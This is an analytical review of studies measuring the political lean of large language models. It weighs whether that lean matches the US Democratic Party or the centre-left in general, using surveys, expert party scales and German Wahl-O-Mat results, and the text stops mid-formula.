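# Whether the Left Lean Measured in Language Models Is That of the US Democratic Party or of the Centre-Left in General

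## The tests, the two axes and what each explanation predicts

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text to answer whatever a user types. Since about 2023, researchers have given the best-known models political questionnaires and scored the replies as they would score a voter's. Most of these tests place the models left of centre.

In the United States, "left of centre" in practice means the Democratic Party. In Germany it could mean the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens or Die Linke, which disagree on many issues. The finding that models lean left of centre therefore has three possible explanations. The American reading is that the lean matches the profile of the US Democratic Party. The cross-national reading is that it matches a general centre-left profile, close to centre-left parties in many countries. The no-fixed-profile reading is that the models'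 party position depends on the test, and no single party label fits.

All three are claims about how far a model's answers lie from a party's, and researchers measure that distance in different ways.

### Three kinds of test and their yardsticks

The Political Compass test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements. Respondents pick one of four answers to each, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and the website converts the answers into an economic and a social coordinate. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, list the instruments used in earlier studies of language models, and the Political Compass appears in more of those studies than any other. They object that this test, like most of the others, doesn't let respondents decline a question, so a respondent without a view has to produce one.

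Political Compass scores respondents against a centre it chose itself, not one fixed by any country's voters or parties. It also places politicians on the chart, using their speeches, manifestos and voting records. *The US Presidential Election 2024* (Political Compass, 2024) describes the Democratic ticket of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz as centrist and "still to the right of many European conservative parties". A respondent could therefore land well inside the left-hand half of the chart and still be far from where Political Compass places the Democrats.

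A party-alignment study measures how close a model's answers come to the positions of a party or its voters. Most such studies use the two big American parties. A researcher might put national survey questions to the model and compare its answers with those of Democratic and Republican respondents, or have the model answer once with no instructions and once in the role of a Democrat, then measure the difference between the two sets of answers. Because these studies offer only two parties for comparison, they can match a left-of-centre answer only to the Democrats.

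Perceptions of the Democratic Party's position also depend on who is asked. *How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology and their party's* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports where US adults placed the parties on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 10 (very conservative). The Democratic Party averaged 2.8 and the Republican Party 7.2. People who identify with or lean towards the Democrats placed the Democratic Party at 3.8, while those on the Republican side placed it at 1.8. A study that bases the Democrats' position on public perception therefore has to choose whose ratings to use.

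Voting advice applications come from European election campaigns. Their makers list statements on current national issues and collect each party's answers. The user responds to the same statements, and the program ranks the parties by agreement. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, the Dutch StemWijzer and Switzerland's Smartvote all work in roughly this way. Each application compares the user with the parties standing in one country in one year. This suits the question well because it can show whether a left-leaning respondent is closest to social democrats, greens, liberals or the radical left. But the statements also change with the country, so if a model's closest party changes too, the cause may be the parties or the statements.

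### A matching score

The arithmetic behind these rankings is simple. On the rule that Wahl-O-Mat uses, a respondent who gives the same answer as a party earns two points with it, an answer one step away (neutral against agree, say) earns one, and the opposite answer earns none. The match is the points earned divided by the points available. Take three statements and two invented parties:

| Statement | Respondent | Party A | Party B |
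|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income tax on the highest earners | agree | agree | disagree |
| Admit fewer asylum seekers | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Legalise active euthanasia | agree | neutral | agree |

The respondent earns 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 out of 6 points with Party A, a match of 50%, and 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 points with Party B, a match of 67%. Party B is the nearest party, although it rejects the respondent's view on tax outright.

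Many applications let the user count a statement double. If this respondent does so for the tax question, Party A rises to 5 points out of 8 (63%) and Party B falls to 4 out of 8 (50%), which reverses their order without changing any answer. Swapping the asylum statement for a second one about taxes would have much the same effect. So the "nearest party" partly reflects the questionnaire's mix of economic and social statements. It also does not show how good the match is, since a party can be nearest with a score of 51%.

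A respondent who answered "neutral" to all three statements would score 67% with Party A and 50% with Party B, only because Party A answered "neutral" to one of them. This matters for language models, which often avoid taking sides. Wachter and colleagues warn that choosing a middle option such as "maybe" is not the same as refusing to answer, but the score above does not distinguish between the two.

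### Two axes, and how countries bundle them

Political scientists score economic and social opinions separately because the two often don't go together. This also makes the mix of statements matter more.

The economic axis runs from parties that want an active state to parties that want a smaller one, with less tax, regulation and public spending and more in private hands. The social axis covers civil liberties, gender, migration, crime and national identity. European researchers call it GAL-TAN, for green, alternative and libertarian at one end and traditional, authoritarian and nationalist at the other. Their usual source for party positions is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), in which political scientists score the parties of the country they study from 0 to 10. According to Pew Research Center, 609 specialists rated 279 parties for the 2024 round, which covered five non-EU countries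 and every EU member state except Luxembourg.

Experts receive a definition with each scale. The CHES team's *Belgium Questionnaire 2014*, for instance, describes "libertarian" or "postmaterialist" parties as those that favour wider personal freedoms. *Bridging the Pond* (Struthers, Hare and Bakker, 2019) adapted the scales so that experts could rate American and European parties together. It removed the word "libertarian" from the social scale because in the United States the word names a party and a creed that do not correspond to European usage. It kept the three examples of personal freedom: abortion, same-sex marriage and active euthanasia.

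How strongly the two axes correlate depends heavily on the country. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, pooled twelve international survey programmes with national election studies and placed 2.13 million people in 155 countries on common scales, including social liberalism and economic left-right. They left the question that asks people to place themselves on a left-right line out of the model so they could later check the scales against it.

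Ibrahim and colleagues' social scale runs from liberal to conservative, so a positive correlation with self-placement means that people who call themselves right-wing tend to be socially conservative. The correlation is +0.51 in the United States, the highest figure they report, +0.40 in Canada and Australia, and +0.37 in France. It is −0.13 in Slovakia and −0.12 in Czechia, so people there who call themselves left-wing are slightly more conservative on matters such as abortion, homosexuality and immigration. Ibrahim and colleagues say this is because people in those countries still associate the word "left" with the communist regime.

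The United States is also unusual in how strongly people's economic positions correlate with their social ones. Across 96 countries, the median within-country correlation is 0.01, which is effectively zero. The United States has the highest at +0.54, ahead of Canada (+0.48), the Netherlands (+0.37) and Switzerland (+0.27). The correlation is only +0.18 in Sweden, and it is negative in Hungary.

These figures describe citizens, and parties can be more consistent than the people who vote for them. The figures also contain measurement error, which pulls correlations towards zero, and on the economic scale the national election studies share only five questions with the other surveys. But such error is unlikely to explain why one country reaches +0.54 while the median is about zero. Someone's view on abortion is a fair basis for guessing their view on taxes in the United States, but a worthless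 one in most of the world, so "left" is a much more specific description in the United States than elsewhere.

### The Democrats among European parties

The American reading also requires placing the Democrats on a scale that includes European parties, and the available measurements only partly agree on where they fall.

Researchers at the Manifesto Project sort the statements in party platforms by topic. Sahil Chinoy analysed their data in a *New York Times* article, which the blog post *The Dems aren't the extremists fergawdsakes* (2019) quotes at length. He found that the Democrats were close to Germany's SPD and Britain's Labour Party, but that they stood to the right of the median platform from 2000 to 2012. The two findings are compatible if the SPD and Labour were near the middle in those years. Chinoy's score combines economic topics with social ones, such as references to a "national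 way of life", so it cannot show whether the parties are close on the economic axis, the social axis or both.

Expert surveys keep the axes apart but have a problem of their own, since an American expert and a Danish one may not mean the same thing by "4 out of 10". de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions*, set out to measure that difference. Their CHES data cover 434 parties in 48 countries, and every expert had also scored three fictitious parties with identical descriptions. The fictitious parties act as a common reference. The model is

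Y = α + βX + error,

where Y is the score an expert gives a party, X is the party's true position, α is the expert's habit of placing everything too far left or right, and β is the habit of exaggerating or shrinking the distances between parties. Because all the experts scored the same three fictitious parties, the researchers can estimate each expert's α and β and then recover X.

North American experts placed parties too far left, by an average of 0.14 on a scale whose standard deviation is 0.81. Correcting for this moves the Democrats to the right, though not far enough to make them a party of the right. It moves Joe Biden and the Democrats in Congress more than it moves the Republicans. With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the correction changed the average party's position by only 0.022 and no party's by more than 0.099.

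That is hard to reconcile with the Political Compass verdict, and so are the results of a third dataset, the Global Party Survey. The survey, directed by Pippa Norris of Harvard, collects ratings from almost 2,000 experts. Walker (2020), in *Trump's Republicans compared to the rest of the world's political parties*, reports that it places the Republicans near Britain's Conservatives and the French Republicans on a conventional liberal-conservative scale, and that it places some governing parties of the European right further right than the Republicans on economics. If the Republicans are level with mainstream European conservative parties, the Democrats can hardly be to the right of many of those parties.

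On economics, the most defensible placement for the Democrats is beside the moderate social democrats or a little to their right. Researchers have less evidence for placing them on the social axis. *Analyzing the cross-national comparability of party positions* (2020) notes that economic placements compare well across the EU, while the core issues of the social dimension differ between countries. A party's neighbours can also change greatly from one scale to the next. Walker reports that on the rights of ethnic minorities, the Republicans move away from the British Conservatives and closer to Austria's Freedom Party.

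Green and liberal parties complicate the comparison further. European green parties are usually left-wing on economics and near the liberal end of the social axis, whereas a liberal party such as Germany's FDP combines social liberalism with free-market economics. The Democrats include voters and politicians with views close to each of these. A model that consistently answers like a Democrat might therefore match the SPD most closely on one list of statements, the Greens on another and a liberal party on a third.

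### Questions that separate Democrats from the European centre-left

Democrats and most west European centre-left parties support legal abortion and same-sex marriage, so a model that gives the same answers could fit either reading. The five questions below are more useful for telling the readings apart, though none of them separates the Democrats from every centre-left party in Europe.

1. How large should the welfare state be? Struthers and colleagues described a fictitious party that supports a welfare state and a social market economy but opposes state ownership. Specialists in American politics scored it 3.6 out of 10, clearly on the left. Those who also study Britain, France or Germany gave it 4.7, close to the centre. The scaling used only about three dozen experts, but de la Cerda and colleagues, with 666, likewise found North American experts placing a mild pro-welfare party much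 further left than others did. A demand for more redistribution than this is ordinary for a European social democrat and ambitious for a Democrat.

2. Should the state pay for health care directly? Struthers and colleagues gave health care a scale of its own in their transatlantic survey. Labour founded Britain's tax-funded National Health Service and still defends it. The Democrats' main reform, the Affordable Care Act of 2010, subsidises private insurance, and a single public insurer is the programme of the party's left wing.

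3. Should the country admit fewer immigrants? Denmark's Social Democrats moved to the right on migration for the 2019 election, as Walker recounts, and came first. The Democrats were then campaigning against Donald Trump's restrictions. The comparison needs care, because experts themselves disagree about where the Democrats stand. In simulations, Struthers and colleagues could detect a one-point gap between two groups of experts 97% of the time for the party's general social position but only 32% of the time for its immigration policy; detection fails, they explain, where experts' scores are widely scattered.

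4. Should minorities receive preferential treatment? In the same survey, Struthers and colleagues described a pragmatic party that backs anti-discrimination law and opposes minority quotas, and experts on all four countries put it near the middle of the social scale. Democrats have long defended race-conscious university admissions, a policy with few direct counterparts in European party programmes.

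5. Should active euthanasia be legal? It is one of the standard examples of personal freedom in the social scale that Struthers and colleagues used. Belgium legalised it in 2002 under a coalition of liberals, socialists and greens. In the United States the matter falls to the states, several of which let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to dying patients but not administer them.

The evidence on the first question is the strongest because experts scored identical descriptions. The contrasts on health care and euthanasia are based on laws that parties have passed, which also reflect what each country's institutions allowed.

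### What each reading predicts

Germany and Britain are poor places to test the American reading against the cross-national one. If the Democrats' platform resembles those of the SPD and Labour, a model with a Democratic profile and a model with a general centre-left profile should both land near those two parties. Denmark is a better test, because a Democratic profile should differ from the Danish Social Democrats on migration. Slovakia and Czechia may be better still. A respondent who is moderately left on economics and firmly liberal on social questions would probably match a liberal party there more closely than one that voters regard as left-wing. That result would count against the cross-national reading, because a centre-left profile that doesn't match the left in part of Europe is less general than that reading claims.

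The relation between the two axes is a separate test. Americans' economic and social views align to a degree that is rare elsewhere, so a model with a specifically American profile should pair them the same way even when the questions come from a country where they don't align. Consistent pairing alone would not show that the profile is American, because European social democrats and greens are also left on both axes. How far left the economic answers are would distinguish an American profile from a European one.

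| Reading | Nearest party in a European system | Answers on the five questions | Relation between the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | The party most like the Democrats: moderate social democrats in Germany or Britain, possibly liberals where the left is socially conservative | A moderate welfare state; subsidised private health insurance acceptable; no restrictive turn on immigration, even in Denmark; support for race-conscious measures; no firm call for active euthanasia | Social answers clearly liberal, economic answers only moderately left; the same pairing in every country |
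| Cross-national | The main centre-left party in most countries | A larger welfare state; publicly funded health care; little enthusiasm for quotas; openness to euthanasia; no clear prediction on immigration, where centre-left parties differ | Left on both, with economic answers as far left as those of European social democrats |
| No fixed profile | Changes with the statements, the answer options and the weights, even within one country | A mixture that fits no party and shifts with the wording | Differs from test to test |

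## The case that the lean matches the US Democratic Party

There is ample evidence that the lean matches the Democratic Party, most of it from American data. Researchers have compared language models with Democratic voters, with Democratic members of Congress and with ordinary Americans' judgements of which party a text favours. In nearly every comparison, the models lean towards the Democrats.

Many combinations of views count as left of centre, and the American reading is that models reproduce the Democratic Party's in particular. On this reading, models not only prefer Democrats to Republicans but also take the positions Democrats take, about as firmly as Democrats do, and in the words Democrats use. The best argument for it is that very different methods agree. A multiple-choice survey may force a model to give an opinion it would not express in ordinary use, and a word count may pick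 up a text's topic instead of its slant. But these errors are largely unrelated, so they are unlikely to favour the same party by accident.

### What models write about political issues

Many people ask chatbots to write something but few ask them to fill in a questionnaire, so Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the test in *IssueBench* from real requests. They collected 1.77 million opening messages from five datasets of chatbot conversations and kept the English ones about politics. From these they extracted 212 issues, such as "AI regulation", and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", with the users' spelling mistakes left in. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, and combining these with the templates gives 2.49 million possible prompts.

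The experiments used 1,000 of the templates and eight models from 2024: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered every prompt five times. The larger Llama model then labelled each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. The researchers checked these labels against 500 texts they had labelled by hand. The Llama model scored 0.77 on a measure that equals 1 for perfect labelling, and 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same stance. It almost never mistook a favourable text for a hostile one.

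The neutral wording shows a model's default stance, the position its text takes when the user has not asked for one. On more than 70% of the issues, each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts. That stance was often neutral. GPT-4o-mini was neutral on 69 of the 180 issues where it had a majority stance, including the ethics of abortion. Some of its firm positions were uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence. But it also wrote favourably, and very consistently, about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which Americans disagree about.

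To compare the models with parties, Röttger and colleagues turned to iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer yes-or-no questions about politics. Twenty of its questions matched issues in the test. The researchers took the answers of Americans who called themselves Democratic or Republican voters and gave each group a score on each issue:

score = share in favour − share against

The score runs from −1 (everyone against) to +1 (everyone in favour). A model's score is based on the share of its texts on each side, with neutral texts counting for neither. The distance between a model and a party is the average gap between their scores across the 20 issues.

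| Distance to | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | OLMo 2 13B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic voters | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Republican voters | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| All US voters | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

A gap of 0.28 between two groups of voters would mean that their support differed by 14 percentage points, and a gap of 0.8 would mean a difference of 40 points. The models were closer to Democrats on all but three of the issues. They barely differed from one another, and Qwen, a Chinese company's model, was as close to the Democrats as Llama was.

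The paper gives two scores for Democratic voters on legalising same-sex marriage, +0.88 and +0.96. It shows the calculation for +0.88 (94% in favour minus 6% against), while +0.96 would require a split of 98% to 2%. The models scored between +0.91 and +0.95, so whether they were slightly more or slightly less favourable than Democratic voters depends on which score is correct. Either way, they were far closer to the Democrats than to Republicans, who scored −0.24. The discrepancy changes a model's average distance to the Democrats by at most 0.003.

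Twenty issues are a small sample, and Röttger and colleagues say it is unclear whether they represent American politics as a whole. People who volunteer answers on a political website may also not be typical of their party. Still, this is the best evidence that the models' positions match those of the Democratic Party, because it comes from the kind of writing users request.

### The vocabulary of Congress

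If the lean matches the Democratic Party's, models should also use Democrats' words. Rozado (2025) tested this in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, by comparing models' output with speeches in Congress.

Rozado searched remarks by members of Congress from 2010 to 2022 for two-word terms that one party used far more than the other. He ranked the terms by a chi-squared statistic, which grows as usage becomes more lopsided, removed those that were rare in the *New York Times*, and kept 1,000 for each party. The Democratic list includes "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "affordable care", and the Republican list includes "illegal immigrants", "southern border" and "balanced budget".

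Twenty chat models then wrote policy recommendations for the United States on 27 topics, along with comments on 290 public figures. Rozado compared how often each term appeared in a model's output with how often each party used it. The measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical and rises as they move apart:

score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

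A negative score means that the model's vocabulary is closer to the Democrats'. All 20 chat models had negative scores.

To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and compared the results with the ratings of AllSides, an organisation that classifies media from left to right. The correlation was 0.80, which strongly supports using the method to rank texts from more Democratic to more Republican.

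However, the correlation doesn't show where the neutral point lies. It would still be 0.80 if every outlet's score moved towards the Democrats by the same amount. This matters because, as Rozado cautions, Democratic terms may be more common in everyday English. "Gun violence" and "health insurance" come up in ordinary conversation more often than "fiscal year" or "government spending" do. If so, any chatbot that writes plain English will appear somewhat Democratic.

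Rozado's report includes two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which Rozado had trained on politically slanted text. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic terms than Republican ones, but RightwingGPT favoured Republican terms only slightly. Rozado speculates that Democratic terms may be closer to everyday English, but notes that LeftwingGPT may just be the more extreme of the two models.

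The prompts also weaken the case for a specifically American lean, because they were about US policy and American vocabulary was almost bound to appear. A German social democrat writing in English about American health insurance would probably use "affordable care" too. Rozado's word count is therefore better evidence that the models lean left than that they lean towards the American left in particular. Rozado says that the analysis is mostly from an American standpoint and may not apply elsewhere.

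### From the first surveys to the chatbots of 2026

The link with American liberals goes back to the first large survey tests. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question they recorded the probability that a model assigned to each answer, then compared those probabilities with a group's actual answers:

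alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1), averaged over all questions

N is the number of possible answers. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the group's answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the model's. Suppose there are four possible answers, half the group picks the first and half the second, and the model always picks the first. Half the group has to move one step, so W is 0.5 and the alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

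OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model tuned with human feedback, was closest to people who call themselves liberal (a similarity score of 0.721), further from the "very liberal" (0.711) and furthest from the "very conservative" (0.661). This ordering fits the view that the lean matches the Democratic Party, since the model was closest to mainstream liberals rather than to people at the edge of the scale.

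The size of the scores supports this case less well. Liberals were the tuned model's nearest group, but it matched them less closely than the older base model davinci did. Davinci, which was trained only to predict text, scored 0.774 with the same liberals. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the tuned model's worse match to its near-certainty, since on most questions it put more than 99% of the probability on one answer. It gave answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which exaggerates how much liberals agree with each other. On religion, the tuned model was closer to conservatives.

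Later studies tested a wider range of models. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put American survey questions to 43 models, of which 19 came from the United States, 17 from China, five from Europe and two from the Middle East. Most leaned centre-left or left.

In a study presented in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans judged replies from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were slanted towards Democratic views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where one of the researchers works, readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

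*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct comparison with American voters. The researchers gave models 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, and placed people and models on one scale. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. All of the 41 models compared were on the Democratic side, and the most conservative were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. The prompt told each model to pretend to be a US voter, but the results don't depend much on that instruction. When the researchers removed it, agreement with the original answers was still about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

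The *Washington Post* tested six chatbots in June 2026. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the share of replies that gave only left-leaning arguments: 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (from the right-wing platform Gab), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93%. GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer.

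The results for Grok are less clear. In the *Post* test, it gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones, although it gave only a right-leaning position on trans rights. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a separate test of four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions about the news. The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right.

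The *Post* test only partly supports the view that the lean matches the Democratic Party. GPT-5.5 backed a single-payer health system (one public insurer), which the party's left wing wants. A left-or-right label does not distinguish that position from support for the Affordable Care Act, so a model with a mainstream Democrat's views and one well to the party's left would both count as left-leaning.

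### Why the nearest of two parties says little

Nearly all the evidence so far has the same problem. When Democrats and Republicans are the only options, any respondent left of the midpoint between them is closer to the Democrats, however far left that respondent is.

A group needs little in common with the Democrats to be closer to them than to the Republicans. On same-sex marriage, Democrats score +0.88 and Republicans −0.24, so any group above the midpoint of +0.32 is closer to the Democrats. Voters of Germany's SPD, its Greens and its free-market FDP would probably all be above it, although these parties disagree sharply about taxes and public spending. Adding more issues doesn't solve the problem, because someone who took the most left-wing position possible on all 20 would still be nearest to the Democrats, as long as Democratic voters were to the left of Republican voters on each one.

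This also weakens the argument from agreement between methods. Surveys, word counts and readers' judgements have different flaws, but all of these studies used the same two parties as the only options, so a general centre-left lean would have produced the same agreement.

Evidence that the lean is specifically Democratic would need to meet a stricter standard. The models would need to be close to Democrats in absolute terms, take firm positions where Democrats agree and mixed ones where Democrats are divided, and match Democrats better than another left-of-centre party. IssueBench allows the first two comparisons. The third requires more parties, which researchers have since added by using IssueBench in Sweden.

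The average gap of 0.28 in the first comparison is fairly small. The models do worse on the second, taking more extreme positions than the voters of either party on 10 of the 20 issues, mostly in the progressive direction.

Some of that overshoot may come from comparing one model with the average of a large group. An individual Democrat who answers yes or no scores exactly +1 or −1 on every issue, while the party average is less extreme unless Democrats are unanimous. If 80% of Democrats support a policy, the party scores +0.60, and a model that backs the policy in 90% of its texts scores +0.80. The model's score is more extreme than the party's, even though it takes the same position as most Democrats.

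### The death penalty as a test case

The overshoot is harder to explain away on issues that divide Democrats evenly, such as the death penalty, because there is no majority position for a model to exaggerate. Democratic voters on iSideWith scored −0.04, a split of 48% in favour to 52% against, while the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. A score of about −0.5 is a clear lean against the death penalty. Because neutral texts count for neither side, it could mean that half the texts opposed the death penalty and half were neutral, or that three quarters opposed it and a quarter supported it.

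Other polls give different figures for Democrats' support for the death penalty. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans favor the death penalty for those convicted of murder* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey in which 66% of adults were in favour. Among Democrats and people who lean towards the party, 51% were in favour and 48% opposed. Gallup found much lower support among Democrats in October 2025, at 32%, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

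The table converts these polls to the IssueBench scale. Where only the share in favour is available, the conversion counts everyone else as opposed, which gives the group's lowest possible score.

| Group | In favour | Score | Gap to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic voters, iSideWith | 48% | −0.04 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| Democrats and leaners, Pew Research Center | 51% | +0.03 | 0.50 to 0.54 |
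| Democrats, Gallup | 32% | −0.36 or higher | at least 0.11 to 0.15 |
| All US adults, Pew Research Center | 66% | +0.34 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Republicans and leaners, Pew Research Center | 84% | +0.68 or higher | at least 1.15 to 1.19 |

The polls differ partly because Pew groups independents who lean Democratic with Democrats, whereas Gallup reports independents separately. Whether people answer online or by telephone also matters. Pew Research Center's *Greater support for death penalty in online panel surveys than telephone surveys* shows that in September 2019, 65% of Americans favoured the death penalty in Pew's online panel, compared with 55% in a telephone poll taken at about the same time. Gallup has traditionally polled by telephone.

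The size of the gap depends heavily on the poll, but in all three the models are more opposed to the death penalty than Democrats are, and much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The Democrats are therefore the nearest party on this issue, although the models' position is not the Democratic one.

Such strong opposition to the death penalty would be unremarkable in Europe, where EU law forbids it and mainstream parties of the left and right accept the ban. A position can therefore be well to the left of Democratic voters without being radical by European standards. But this opposition doesn't make the models' profile centre-left, because a European conservative would give the same answer.

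### Activists and educated voters as the comparison

Defenders of the American reading can reply that models should be compared with the party's activists, officials and highly educated supporters rather than with its average voter. Such people write much of what the public reads about politics, and they tend to hold more consistent views than the average voter. The death penalty fits this reply quite well, because the party's 2016 and 2020 platforms called for abolition while its voters were divided, although the 2024 platform dropped the demand.

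Some older evidence suggests that the models match educated voters in particular. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's tuned models were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and on high incomes. But the differences were small. For text-davinci-003, alignment was 0.708 with people earning $100,000 or more and 0.692 with those earning less than $30,000. They also compared groups by one characteristic at a time, so the results cannot show whether the models match educated Democrats better than Democrats in general.

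Aldahoul and colleagues provide better evidence on committed partisans. In their survey comparison, the most liberal models, including GPT-4o, were considerably to the left of the average strong Democrat, and the most conservative models were near weak Democrats. "Strong Democrat" therefore describes the position of many of the models reasonably well, and better than "Democrat" does.

The models also resemble strong partisans in how consistently they take one side. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. A variance of 0 means every answer is on the same side, and 1 means an even split. The models averaged 0.60, strong partisans of both parties 0.61, and the median voter about 0.79. A variance of 0.60 corresponds to roughly 82% of answers on one side, and 0.79 to roughly 73%.

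The match is looser on individual issues. About half of all the models' issue positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat. That alone is consistent with a match, since a typical strong Democrat would also be to the left of the group's average about half the time. But the share varied by issue. On health care, welfare, government spending and climate, a large majority of the models were to the left of strong Democrats. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most were between strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

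This pattern counts against the reply, because activists who were simply more committed than other Democrats should be further left on immigration and guns as well. But the comparison is again between individual models and a group average, which could explain some of the pattern. If nearly all strong Democrats support a health policy, a model that supports it too will be slightly to the left of their average. Comparing the models with individual strong Democrats would show how much of the pattern remains.

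Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions that had come before Congress since 2007, and compared them with members of Congress. The models looked moderate on the main dimension of party conflict, where they fell at various points between the two parties. On a second dimension, which political scientists usually connect with civil rights, they were more liberal than most Democratic members.

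The vote comparison can't confirm that models resemble Democratic politicians, and it isn't good evidence that they are more moderate than those politicians. The models sided with the Republican majority about as often as with the Democratic one. But Aldahoul and colleagues note that a bill's description rarely makes clear which side is the liberal one, and a model that guessed would also end up between the parties.

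Even where the evidence supports this reply, it makes the American reading harder to distinguish from the centre-left one, because the Democratic Party's left wing has more in common with the European centre-left than the average Democratic voter does. The Democratic left wants single-payer health insurance, a larger welfare state and abolition of the death penalty, and European social democrats mostly defend equivalents that already exist. Both readings therefore predict the same answers on those issues. Their predictions still differ somewhat on immigration, where Aldahoul and colleagues found most models to the right of strong Democrats.

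## The case that the lean is centre-left in any party system

European election questionnaires can match a left-leaning respondent with several parties, including social democrats, greens, socialists and liberals. If language models lean centre-left in any party system, their answers to statements written for each country's election should place them near that country's main centre-left parties.

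European tests could easily have contradicted that prediction, but for the most part they have not. They might have found that models trained largely on English text had no coherent position on Germany's constitutional debt limit or its student grants, or that the models landed near the FDP, which is as liberal as the Democrats on many social questions.

### Germany's 2025 Wahl-O-Mat

The Wahl-O-Mat for the February 2025 election had 38 statements, on subjects from military aid for Ukraine to a 15-euro minimum wage. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) gave these statements to OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek R1. They asked each model for a favourable, neutral or unfavourable view, ran every prompt five times and used the Wahl-O-Mat's formula, including its double weights, to calculate agreement.

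| Party | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 (small) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 79.6% | 84.8% | 73.6% | 79.3% |
| SPD (social democrats) | 75.3% | 86.3% | 68.1% | 76.6% |
| Die Linke (socialists) | 80.7% | 77.5% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| BSW (a breakaway from Die Linke) | 65.1% | 67.5% | 56.8% | 63.1% |
| CDU/CSU (Christian democrats) | 47.5% | 45.2% | 49.4% | 47.3% |
| FDP (free-market liberals) | 40.6% | 43.5% | 51.9% | 45.3% |
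| AfD (radical right) | 26.9% | 25.4% | 32.2% | 28.2% |

The paper's text gives the AfD's average as 33%, but the three models' figures average 28.2%.

On this scale, a respondent who answered at random would show about 50% agreement with any party that takes sides. The models' 47% agreement with the CDU/CSU is therefore no better than chance, and their 28% with the AfD is well below it.

The BSW and the FDP, in the middle of the table, have roughly opposite profiles. The BSW combines left-wing economics with a restrictive line on migration. Models that were liberal only on social questions should have matched the FDP well, and models that were left-wing only on economics should have matched the BSW about as well as Die Linke. But both parties scored well below the three that are left-wing on both axes. A study of Democrats and Republicans could not find this, because neither party has the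 FDP's or the BSW's combination of views.

These scores don't describe the models' default stance. DeepSeek V3 at first replied that, as an AI, it could not give personal opinions, so Dormuth and colleagues told it to take the role of a voter. They sometimes had to ask GPT-4o to behave like a human.

Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same statements to GPT-3.5, DeepSeek's chat model and xAI's Grok 3 mini 100 times each. They counted only identical answers as agreement, whereas the Wahl-O-Mat gives half credit for an answer one step away. In German, GPT-3.5 agreed with the Greens on 84% of the statements, the SPD on 76%, Die Linke on 66%, the CDU/CSU and FDP on 45% each, and the AfD on 26%. DeepSeek agreed most with the SPD (71%), then the Greens (63%). Even Grok, which xAI had said it wanted to be less "woke", agreed most with the Greens (66%) and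 the SPD (63%) when asked in English.

Kurtulus and Kruspe also mapped the models and parties, using a statistical method to compress their 38 answers into two dimensions. The left-leaning parties (the SPD, the Greens and Die Linke) formed a cluster, with the FDP far away. The models were closer to that cluster than to any other party but lay outside it. Kurtulus and Kruspe attribute this gap to the models' more frequent neutral answers and refusals.

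### Model size and the language of the question

Three models in one study could be a fluke of those products. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave the same questionnaire to freely downloadable models of different sizes, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). They calculated agreement by the Wahl-O-Mat's rule, without the double weights. They then imagined a parliament whose seats reflected a model's agreement with each party, and calculated the average position of those seats:

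θ = Σ (position × seats) / Σ seats

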